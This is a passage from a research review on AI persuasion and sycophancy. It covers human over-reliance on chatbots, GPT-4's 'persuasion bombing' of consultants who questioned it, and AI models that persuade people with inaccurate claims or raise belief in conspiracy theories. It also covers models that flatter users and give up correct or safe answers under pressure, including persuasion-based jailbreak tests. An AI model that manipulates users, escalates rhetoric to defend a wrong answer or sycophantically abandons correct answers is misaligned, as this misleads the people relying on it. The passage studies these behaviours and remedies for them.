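Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know it was wrong. Someone whose chatbot usually gives good answers has reason to prefer its answer to a guess, and may be unable to tell that it will get a question about a turtle wrong. When the researchers gave the same questions to three newer models, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The experiments show how much damage unreliable advice can do when people can't recognize it, but not that people were careless or that they would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if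 the advice were usually right.

Financial incentives made a small difference. In some groups, people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. When they could ask the AI for help and were reminded of these terms before every question, they consulted it on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3. They declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, and were right 16% of the time instead of 11%. People with money at stake and no AI declined far more often, 41% of the time. In the fourth experiment, the averages imply that over six questions someone without AI would have lost about four cents and someone with AI about 39 cents.

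Shaw and Nave varied an AI's accuracy without telling participants. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in their experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right. They noticed some of its errors, but still followed it 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

### Models that defend their answers

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can question it, but this is a good test only if right answers hold up better than wrong ones.

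Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to check the work of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They had to recommend one of a fictitious company's clothing brands for investment, and the researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its recommendation, it tended to add statistics that supported it. If they pressed further, it apologized and flattered them without changing its conclusion. If they kept pressing, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. The researchers call this behavior "persuasion bombing".

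The study shows that a model can respond with more persuasion when a user questions it in search of a correction. The evidence that the questioning caused the escalation is weaker, because nobody randomly assigned consultants to question the model harder. Some may have kept asking because GPT-4 did not change its answer. Longer conversations also leave room for more tactics. Walsh does not report how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation after GPT-4 defended it.

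Accounts of the study also differ. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244, so the 72 may be only those who challenged GPT-4. BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, describes what appears to be the same experiment. It reports that people who used GPT-4 for business problem-solving did 23% worse than people without it, and that even participants who had been warned about wrong answers didn't challenge the output. If this is the same experiment and the 72 are only those who challenged GPT-4, they were a minority, and most of the drop in performance came from consultants who never challenged the model.

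Downes, a commentator on education and technology, objects that GPT-4 is out of date and doubts that the task has a correct answer. If it has none, GPT-4 was only defending a judgment, as a consultant might. Many models abandon right answers when a user merely expresses doubt, so GPT-4's behavior does not show that models always defend their answers.

### Political opinions

Political positions have no answer key, but researchers can still measure how far opinions move and check the factual claims that moved them.

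*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) found that models were most persuasive when they filled their arguments with information. People tended to change their views more in conversations that contained more factual claims. But the instructions that made models more persuasive in this way also made their claims less accurate.

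In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked whether AI could also beat expert persuaders. Across four experiments and 18,978 text conversations, British participants talked to either a person or one of several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table gives the human persuaders' effect in points, compared with a chat unrelated to politics, and the AI's lead over them.

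| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but the coaching didn't significantly improve their results.

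The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write at the debaters' speed and length. It normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI won by giving more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of people and models, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have persuaded people too.

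This explanation fits the evidence but is probably incomplete. Slowing the AI changed the length and speed of its messages as well as the number of claims. Coaching raised the debaters' output by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies only four or five claims per conversation. Yet the coached debaters matched an AI that made more than twice as many. Each claim may be more persuasive when a person makes it, or each additional claim may persuade less than the one before.

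Listeners could hardly tell when they were hearing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so the choice of model affected how well informed people were, whether or not they noticed.

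In the fourth experiment, listeners could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. Most of the effects had worn off by the follow-up surveys. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

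These figures aren't comparable with the quiz results. Listeners can all move 13 points on a scale without any of them changing sides, while a gain of 12 points in quiz accuracy means 12 more answers in every 100 are right. People also have reasons to keep their political opinions, such as party loyalty, that don't apply to trivia answers. Still, among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

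### Conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories resemble quiz answers in that many contradict good evidence, but they also resemble opinions because researchers usually measure belief in them on a scale. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested whether the same method could also increase belief.

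In three experiments, 2,724 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Then they discussed it with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue either for the theory or against it. The experiments used different versions of the model.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against |
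|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at countering them. OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference. One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior, and ended 99% sure. When the model argued for a theory rather than against it, people rated its arguments as stronger and less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more.

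The averages don't show one advantage of the truth, which is that it more often produced large changes in belief. With the safeguards removed, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for it. More people made small moves toward belief than made large moves away from it.

In the quiz experiment, Claude corrected about 41% of people's wrong answers but led them to change only 22% of their right answers to wrong ones. The choice of participants may explain why this result differs from that of Costello and colleagues. Quiz takers often knew the answer and could use that knowledge to resist a false argument. Costello and colleagues deliberately chose people who were unsure about the theory in question, so they had less basis for resisting. Their results may not apply to people who firmly reject a theory.

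The effect was also reversible. Afterward, everyone who had heard arguments for a theory learned that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected the model's false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, leaving people less convinced than they were at the start. The correction came immediately, so nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it. Someone who uses such a chatbot outside an experiment may never learn that it misled them.

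### Remedies for over-reliance

The best remedies reduce harmful persuasion much more than beneficial persuasion.

Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in conspiracy belief by more than half and had little effect on the model's success against conspiracies. Part of the cut came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, about 15% of the total. In these, it often began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. For the remaining conversations, Costello and colleagues report a 67% reduction compared with the standard model. But their other figures imply that belief rose by about eight points instead of twelve, a reduction of about a third.

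Accurate claims can still mislead. Even with the new instruction, GPT-4o could select suggestive facts and leave out the context, and a fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find nothing wrong. An operator who wants to spread a conspiracy theory will also leave the instruction out. And the instruction can work only when the model has the right information, so telling Step 3.5 Flash to be accurate would probably not have helped it identify the turtle's color.

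Limiting the length and speed of a model's messages also makes it less persuasive, as happened with the slowed AI. But this should weaken good arguments along with bad ones, so it is more like making listeners harder to persuade in general than helping them tell good arguments from bad.

Another option is to show background passages, such as encyclopedia entries or news reports, next to the model's answer so that people can compare it with evidence. How well this works depends on where the passages come from. Technion's *Who says that's true?*, a summary of research at the Israeli university, reports that many people who checked a chatbot's information looked only at whether it had accurately represented the sources it selected. They didn't open and compare several sources, and often settled for recognizing a website's name. This kind of check can catch an invented quotation but not a one-sided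 selection of sources. Passages would be more useful if the persuading model didn't choose them and they included evidence against its answer.

People could also write down their own answer before seeing the model's. Comparing the ten datasets with the movie-review experiments suggests that this protects people from wrong advice but also makes them harder to correct. The tasks and measures differed too much to attribute this difference to the order alone. A direct test would randomly assign people to see the advice before or after they answer.

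Answering first seems most likely to protect people who know something about the question. In the film experiments, people without AI were right about 28% of the time, so writing an answer first would have given some participants a right answer to defend. It wouldn't give one to someone who writes "I don't know", and the quiz teams nearly always took an AI's answer when they had no firm answer of their own.

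Walsh advises checking facts outside the conversation and having separate AI systems criticize the first one's output. Checking elsewhere makes sense if questions inside the chat only produce more persuasion, but the consultant study didn't compare people who checked elsewhere with people who didn't. The other experiments didn't either. Liu and colleagues banned web searches, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people who rejected the AI's answer had looked it up. Their results suggest that most hadn't, because in the third and fourth film experiments, paying people for right answers raised accuracy only among those who had AI advice. If people had been looking up answers, those without AI should have improved too.

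An outside check is also less useful when it isn't independent of the first answer. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked three newer models what vehicle a character drives in the film *Like a Cat on a Highway*, all three got it wrong. Someone who checked Step 3.5 Flash's answer against any of the three would have got another wrong answer, and might have become more confident in the first if the two had agreed.

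## How language models respond when someone argues with them

Researchers can challenge thousands of a language model's answers and count how often it changes them. In early tests, models readily changed their answers. In 2023, Laban and colleagues followed models' answers with challenges such as "Are you sure?". According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the models reversed about 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17% on average. Also in 2023, Xu and colleagues argued repeatedly for false claims and found that models came to adopt them.

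Early tests mostly measured how often a model gave up a right answer, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly. In later tests, researchers therefore argued for right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Three turns of argument

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, built a test called DuET-PD, which works like this:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without any advice.
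2. If its answer is right, a simulated user argues for a wrong one. If its answer is wrong, the user argues for the right one.
3. The researchers ask the question again to see whether the model has changed its answer. They leave this check out of the conversation, so the model doesn't see it in later turns.
4. The user argues twice more, and the researchers check again after each turn.

The test has 650 hard knowledge questions from 13 subjects, including law and physics, and 472 questions about safety. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, picked plausible wrong answers and wrote most of the arguments for them in advance. The simulated user therefore never responded to the tested model's own reasons, though a real person might.

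The table shows results on the knowledge questions after three turns, averaged over seven kinds of argument.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.85% | 51.08% | 85.32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.08% | 71.28% | 96.41% |
| Qwen2-7B | 40.00% | 67.75% | 84.95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.69% | 89.70% | 97.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.38% | 96.65% | 98.74% |
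| Average of all nine models | 38.85% | 79.31% | 93.23% |

Tan and colleagues emphasize a different figure, GPT-4o's 27.32% accuracy after misleading arguments. This is a share of all 650 questions, though at one point they describe it as the share of cases in which GPT-4o kept its right answer. GPT-4o answered 363 questions correctly at first and kept about 178 of those answers, which is 49% of the 363 and 27% of the 650. The other 287 answers were wrong before anyone argued, so GPT-4o would have scored only 55.85% even if it had kept every right answer.

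GPT-4o accepted fewer corrections than Llama-3.1-8B, which Tan and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between capability and adaptability. But Llama-3.1-8B changed nearly every answer, whether right or wrong, so it would be a poor example of adaptability. The rates at which the models changed their answers give discernment scores (d′) of about 1.0 for GPT-4o, 0.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o was harder to persuade than the smaller GPT-4o mini but no better at telling right arguments from wrong ones.

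A similar distinction applies to their warning that newer open models, which anyone can download and run, are becoming more sycophantic. Qwen2.5-7B gave up far more right answers than the older Qwen2-7B, and the newer versions of Llama and Mistral also gave up more. On knowledge questions, though, all three newer versions also accepted more corrections. The newer Qwen was easier to persuade in either direction, and its d′ rose slightly, from about 0.6 to 0.7.

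### Which arguments worked

Every argument in DuET-PD began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. One of the seven versions contained only this claim, and the other six added some kind of appeal. The table covers five of the seven and combines the knowledge and safety questions.

| What followed the stated answer | GPT models: wrong answers corrected | GPT models: right answers given up | Open models: wrong answers corrected | Open models: right answers given up |
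|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.1% | 32.2% | 84.4% | 76.0% |
| Evidence | 85.8% | 40.9% | 82.7% | 74.0% |
| Logic | 85.4% | 40.3% | 83.7% | 73.4% |
| An institution's endorsement | 84.2% | 40.2% | 83.4% | 76.0% |
| Hope or optimism | 79.6% | 34.1% | 79.5% | 65.8% |

Most of the persuasion came from the stated answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise reports that, for short factual answers, the stated answer accounts for almost all of the persuasive effect. For the seven open models, all of them small, adding reasons made no difference or made the argument slightly less persuasive. The argument also had its largest effect on the first turn and smaller effects when repeated.

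Evidence raised the two GPT models' acceptance of right answers by about eight points and of wrong answers by about nine. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models can engage with the substance of an argument. If so, that ability didn't make the two models better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Any evidence for a wrong answer must be false or misapplied, but a model that can't look it up may be unable to detect this.

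### Reasoned replies and casual assertions

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) used arguments that were less artificial. Kim and Khashabi gave eight models questions on subjects such as medicine and logic, and looked for pairs that disagreed. They then presented one model's answer to the other as if a user had sent it. The challenged model had started with the right answer in about half the cases. When it had started with a wrong answer, the challenge always gave the right one.

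| What the user sent | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Challenges that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer to assess, without reasons | 16.4% | 31.7% | 24.1% |
| An answer to assess, with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 56.1% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 53.8% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 84.5% |

Every model was more likely to change its answer when that answer was wrong, however the challenge was worded. As a result, all of these challenges raised accuracy on the disputed questions, though the gain depends on how often the user is right. Accuracy rose from about 50% to about 61% with full reasoning and to about 59% with the bare assertion.

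The wordings in the first and last rows give the model the same information about the question, but the first succeeded 24% of the time and the last 85%. Kim and Khashabi attribute the difference to the last wording's casual, assertive style. But the first wording is also a request to assess the answer together with the model's own earlier analysis, while "The answer should be C" could come from someone who has the answer key. A fairer test of style would include a request for an assessment in both wordings and change only the tone.

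They also conclude that casual assertion makes models give in indiscriminately, but the average rates suggest otherwise. The d′, which measures how well models distinguish right advice from wrong, is about 0.8 for the assertion and 0.5 for full reasoning. The assertion mainly made models more willing to switch, and when a model accepts almost all advice, its acceptance rates for right and wrong advice can't differ much.

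Good reasoning mattered to some extent. Kim and Khashabi had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grade the original arguments and the rebuttals in 319 cases. On average, successful rebuttals scored slightly higher than the original arguments, and failed ones scored lower. The models in the study seldom apologized when they gave way, unlike the older models that Laban and colleagues had tested. Instead, they dropped or altered their earlier reasoning to fit the user's answer, which may make the change of answer harder for the user to notice.

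### Whether reasoning makes models better listeners

Many recent models write out their working, often called thinking, before they answer. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how thinking affects both the model arguing and the model being argued with. Seven models, some with thinking switched on or off, tried to talk each other out of right answers to multiple-choice questions.

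Persuaders succeeded about 21 percentage points more often when they sent their thinking along with their message. To find out why, the researchers replaced the thinking with other text. In this test, messages succeeded 46.3% of the time without thinking and 65.8% with it. Replacing the thinking with random text of the same length gave a success rate of 61.6%, and replacing it with a repeated conclusion gave 70.9%. Length and repetition can therefore persuade a model without any reasoning. The content also had some effect, since using another model's thinking on the same question lowered the success rate to 32.4%, perhaps because that thinking often supported a different answer.

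Models that thought before responding were harder to mislead. On average, thinking reduced successful persuasion by 3.4 points when the persuader kept its thinking hidden and by 10.4 points when the persuader shared it. Telling a model without a thinking mode to work step by step helped less. But every listener in this test started with the right answer, so the results don't show whether thinking also makes a model harder to correct.

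Zhao and colleagues also tested chains in which one model persuades a second, which then tries to persuade a third. False answers were usually less persuasive when passed along this way. In one chain, the first model misled the third 54.2% of the time when arguing with it directly, but only 19.6% of the time through a weaker model. On matters of opinion, adding a middle model sometimes raised the success rate slightly, in one case from 63.9% to 65.5%. Misinformation may therefore spread less easily between models than tests on pairs suggest, at least when the question has a right answer.

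Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured corrections as well as lost answers. He told four small open models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. The limits were in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The results for two of the models on the same set of general-knowledge questions were:

| Model and reply limit | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
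|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |

With room for a full reply, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.9 for Qwen3-4B and from about 0.3 to 1.0 for Qwen3-8B. Lee also looked at the models' internal activity just after the challenge. With short replies, the signals that separated wrong answers the model corrected from wrong answers the model kept also helped predict which right answers it would abandon. This suggests a single readiness to change, whether the answer is right or wrong. With full replies, the signals no longer helped predict which right answers the model would abandon.

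The challenge itself may have contributed little to these gains. Lee's models gave their first answer without reasoning, because his program read off the letter the model gave the highest probability. Their long reply to the challenge was their first chance to reason about the question, so a neutral request to explain the answer might have helped as much. Letting the models also reason before their first answer would have shown how much the challenge added.

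*Not One Belief* reports the opposite result for short factual questions. Empty challenges led models to change right answers to wrong ones, but neither these challenges nor asking again corrected wrong answers. The type of question could explain the difference, since a model can use extra space to redo a calculation or compare four options but can't work out a date it never learned.

According to Lee, a challenge raises a model's accuracy when its initial accuracy is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k is the share of right answers it gives up. For Qwen3-4B with full replies, the threshold on these questions is 76%, above its initial accuracy of 66%. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose, so it needs a higher ratio of c to k to gain from a challenge.

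### Tests in 2026

Saadat and Nemzer (*Certainty robustness*, February 2026) asked four models released in 2025 a set of 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They replied "Are you sure?" to each answer and, in a separate conversation, "You are wrong!". The percentages below come from their counts.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers given up after "Are you sure?" | Right answers given up after "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers corrected after "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers corrected after "You are wrong!" |
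|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 1% | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 54% | 23% | 9% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 7% | 71% | 14% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 8% | 19% | 9% | 14% |

The old pattern held for some models and some wordings. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better after being asked "Are you sure?", finishing with 174 right answers. GPT-5.2 fell from 133 right answers to 67 after the same question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely changed after that question, but fell from 131 to 49 when the user said "You are wrong!" By Lee's rule, that challenge would help a model that reacted the same way only if fewer than about 18% of its initial answers were right.

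GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked in opposite orders under these two challenges, so testing only one would have given the wrong order for the other. Saadat and Nemzer used a single wording of each challenge, and a small change might alter the results again. Their overall score is also hard to interpret because it is the average of a model's accuracy before and after the challenge. Llama 4 Scout therefore scored lowest under both challenges, although its accuracy rose slightly each time.

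*FIGS* (2026) tests eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations. It checks whether the models' replies break rules against sycophancy or against coldness toward the user. It doesn't compare answers before and after a challenge, so its results don't show how often the models give up right answers. The models were still often sycophantic, but rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight but made seven of them colder, sometimes severely.

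### Why models give way

The most common explanation for why models give in when someone argues is preference training. People often choose which responses the training favors, and if they sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, the model learns to agree. Saadat and Nemzer cite a 2023 study in which Sharma and colleagues found that people, and the programs trained to predict their ratings, sometimes rated an agreeable wrong answer above a right one. Kim and Khashabi note that OpenAI returned to an earlier version of ChatGPT after reports that the new one was overly sycophantic.

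Preference training is probably not the only reason models give in to users, because some do so before they have had any. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence on base models, which have learned from text but have not yet had this training. An early test found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models, while a 2026 study found that small base models abandoned their answers about half the time when simply challenged. The tests also differed, since some asked base models to complete a piece of text and others made them defend an answer in conversation. Later training also tends to make models more confident, so a finished model might change its answer less often than its base version even if it gives the user's claim just as much weight.

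How an argument is presented also affects whether models accept it. Kim and Khashabi gave models the same two arguments in a single message and asked which answer was more accurate. The models chose the challenger's answer 43.6% of the time, compared with 56.1% when it came as a user's reply. Seven of the eight models, all but GPT-4o mini, favored the challenger more in conversation. Judging both arguments together also produced the largest gain in accuracy. But in the conversation the challenge came last and came from the user, so the comparison doesn't show which of these influenced the models.

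Models flip on some answers because they had little confidence in them. Lee tested Qwen3-4B with full replies and compared right answers that the model abandoned with right answers that it kept. In about 80% of these comparisons, the model had initially been less confident in the answer it abandoned. Low confidence can also explain why models flip more when they are wrong, even if they learn nothing from the argument. Models presumably tend to be less confident in their wrong answers, so any challenge should make them abandon those answers more easily.

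But Qwen3-4B also gave up 11.3% of the right answers it had been at least 90% confident in, and OLMo-2 7B gave up 12.8%. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested only questions that models still answered correctly after the researchers swapped the options, so lucky guesses were less likely. Users' wrong opinions still flipped some of these answers, and flipped more of them when stated over several rounds.

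Models may also have learned to treat an objection as a sign that their answer is wrong, which makes sense outside the laboratory. In these experiments, the researchers challenge every answer, so a bare challenge carries no information about whether the answer is right. Real users probably object more often to wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with 131 right answers and 69 wrong ones. If users objected to wrong answers three times as often as to right ones, an answer that drew an objection would probably be wrong, by odds of 207 to 131.

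When someone tells a model it is wrong, the model should change its answer only if it can find a better one. When told "You are wrong!", Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected only 11 of its 69 wrong answers. It could have checked its work and, if it found no mistake, kept its answer while admitting some doubt.

### Refused requests

Persuasive framing can also make a model comply with requests it should refuse, which researchers call jailbreaking. DuET-PD tests something similar with safety questions that each have one safe option. If the model chose the safe option, the simulated user argued against it. Otherwise, the simulated user argued for the safe option.

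| Model | Safe at first | Safe answers given up | Unsafe answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.17% | 12.47% | 26.33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.21% | 24.35% | 63.74% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74.58% | 26.58% | 61.07% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.03% | 94.16% | 71.65% |
| Average of all nine models | 70.36% | 52.15% | 54.20% |

GPT-4o kept its safe answers much more often than its knowledge answers, but it also rejected about three-quarters of the corrections to its unsafe answers. It had given only about 70 unsafe answers, and the answer key for some of those questions may be debatable. On average, the nine models gave up safe answers about as often as unsafe ones, so they showed almost no discernment. Five of the seven open models gave up safe answers more often than they corrected unsafe ones.

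These rates don't show how often the models would have done something harmful, because a model might pick an unsafe option from a list but refuse to carry out a dangerous request.

Refusals also differ from quiz answers in that the right response to a request can depend on who is asking, which DuET-PD doesn't test. The element midway between boron and fluorine is nitrogen, no matter who asks or why. But a shop's chatbot should give the delivery address on an order to the customer who placed it and not to a stranger. If someone truthfully says they are that customer, the statement should change the chatbot's response.

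A chatbot often can't check a user's claim about who they are. It can test an argument about nitrogen against what it knows about the periodic table, but nothing it has learned shows who is typing. An honest customer and a stranger can write the same words, and the chatbot must then give both the same response unless it has other evidence, such as a login.

It can still weigh the risks. Let p be the chance that the statement is true, b the benefit of helping an honest person, and d the harm of helping a dishonest one. Complying does more good than harm when

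p·b > (1 − p)·d

If accepting a false statement does 20 times as much harm as accepting a true one does good, a model should accept a person's statement only when the probability that it is true is above about 95%. A well-written explanation shouldn't raise that probability if dishonest people can write one just as well. The probability may also fall over time, as dishonest people learn which statements models accept.

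This makes persuasion harder to score than in a quiz. When a chatbot first refuses to give an address and then agrees, the conversation alone doesn't show whether the change was beneficial or harmful. The experimenter has to decide beforehand whether each customer is telling the truth. The test also has to include both honest and dishonest customers, because if all of them were dishonest, a chatbot that refused everyone would get a perfect score.

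## Training a model to accept corrections and resist misinformation

A developer can make a model harder to mislead by rewarding it for keeping its answers, but the model may then keep its wrong answers too. To avoid this, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues designed persuasion-balanced training (PBT), which gives the model equal practice at changing its answer and keeping it.

### How persuasion-balanced training gets its examples

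The examples come from discussions between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, about trivia questions with known answers. (The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.) The procedure has six steps:

1. Each model answers the question alone. When the second model could see the first one's answer, it generally copied it, which left nothing to discuss.
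2. The models take turns as persuader and listener. At every turn, the model writes several replies under different instructions. As persuader, it appeals to logic, to emotion or to its own credibility. As listener, it writes one reply under orders never to change its answer, and another under orders to agree with its partner whenever possible.
3. The partner responds to each reply separately, so the discussion branches into a tree. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.
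4. A program scores each turn by counting the right answers in it and in all the turns that follow from it.
5. Two replies to the same message form a preference pair if they give different answers. The reply with the higher score becomes the preferred one.
6. More pairs favor resisting than accepting, so the researchers drop some of the resisting pairs to balance the two.

The process produced 3,554 training examples. The score in step 4 is

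s(y) = correct(y) + the sum of s over the replies to y

where correct(y) is 1 if turn y states the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the question is again which element lies midway between boron and fluorine. One model has answered nitrogen, its partner has answered carbon, and the first model now has to respond. In this invented tree, it writes two replies:

| Reply | Points for the reply itself | The partner's next answers | Score |
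|---|---|---|---|
| "You're right, it's carbon." | 0 | None, because the models now agree | 0 |
| "I disagree." | 0 | Nitrogen, nitrogen, carbon | 2 |

The reply "I disagree" contains no answer, so it earns no points directly. But the partner abandons the answer "carbon" in two of its three next replies, and "I disagree" is credited with those two points. The model therefore learns to prefer objecting, even without offering an answer, to politely giving in.

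The same sum can also reward a model for rejecting a correct answer. Suppose the first model had started with carbon and its partner with nitrogen, the correct answer. If the first model switches to nitrogen, the branch ends and its reply scores 1. If it keeps carbon and the partner answers nitrogen in all three of its next replies, the refusal scores 3, so training on this pair of replies would teach the model to refuse the correction. Averaging the partner's replies instead of adding them would give both choices a score of 1. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues don't mention an adjustment for this, though their code may contain one. The problem can't arise on the last turn, which has no later replies to add.

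### The preference loss

PBT first trains the model briefly to imitate the preferred replies. It then uses direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model to reduce this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(w) / π₀(w) ) − log( π(l) / π₀(l) ) ] )

Here w is the preferred reply and l is the other one. π is the model's current probability of giving a reply, given the conversation so far, and π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model made before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the other reply, compared with the frozen copy.

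At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and the model becomes twice as likely to give the preferred reply and half as likely to give the other reply, the loss falls to about 0.626.

The formula has no term for accepting or resisting, so the choice of pairs determines what the model learns. If every preferred reply resists the suggestion, the model can reduce its loss by always disagreeing. If half the preferred replies accept and half resist, always disagreeing lowers the loss on half the pairs and raises it on the rest. To do better, the model has to find something that distinguishes right suggestions from wrong ones.

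### What balanced training achieved

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained three models, including Llama-3.1-70B, which is about nine times the size of the models whose discussions it learned from. They then tested each on new trivia discussions. In half of these, the model's side had the right answer and the partner argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the partner was right. The results for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over three training runs, were:

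| Training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

A listener that always adopted the partner's answer would score 50%, and so would one that never did. The untrained model did only slightly better than either. Its discernment score, d′, was about 0.4, and balanced training raised it to about 1.3. Most of the improvement came from the model keeping its right answers more often.

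The 32.2% score for resist-only training probably reflects failed training as well as stubbornness. A model that never changed its answer would have scored 50%, and some resist-only runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all. The effect of stubbornness is clearer in Mistral-7B, where resist-only training raised the share of right answers the model kept from 25% to 65% but cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 66% to 22%.

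Balanced training also raised the overall scores of the smaller models, from 43.2% to 61.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.4% to 56.1% for Mistral-7B. But Mistral-7B corrected 59% of wrong answers, down from 66% before the training, so its whole gain came from resisting misinformation more often. The test discussions came from the same process as the training examples, which may have made them easier for the trained models.

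A test called FARM uses different questions and an adversary that argues for false answers over several rounds. The table gives the share of cases in which the model adopted the false answer.

| Training | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.4% | 44.0% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 57.5% | 68.5% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 29.9% | 17.1% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 38.4% | 41.8% |

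Resist-only training performs best here because the adversary is always wrong. Balanced training helped the largest model a lot but barely helped Mistral-7B. On FARM's questions about common misconceptions, it made both smaller models easier to mislead. The rate at which they were misled rose from 31% to 55% for Mistral-7B and from 33% to 45% for Llama-3.1-8B.

In the "Are you sure?" test, Llama-3.1-70B without balanced training fell from 73.1% accuracy to 40.1% after the challenge. With balanced training, it went from 73.2% to 73.4%. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that the trained model stopped flipping its answers, but steady accuracy could also mean that it changed as many wrong answers to right ones as right answers to wrong ones. Balanced training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy before the challenge from 61.6% to 54.7%, though the trained model lost only about two points when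 challenged, compared with 27 for the untrained model.

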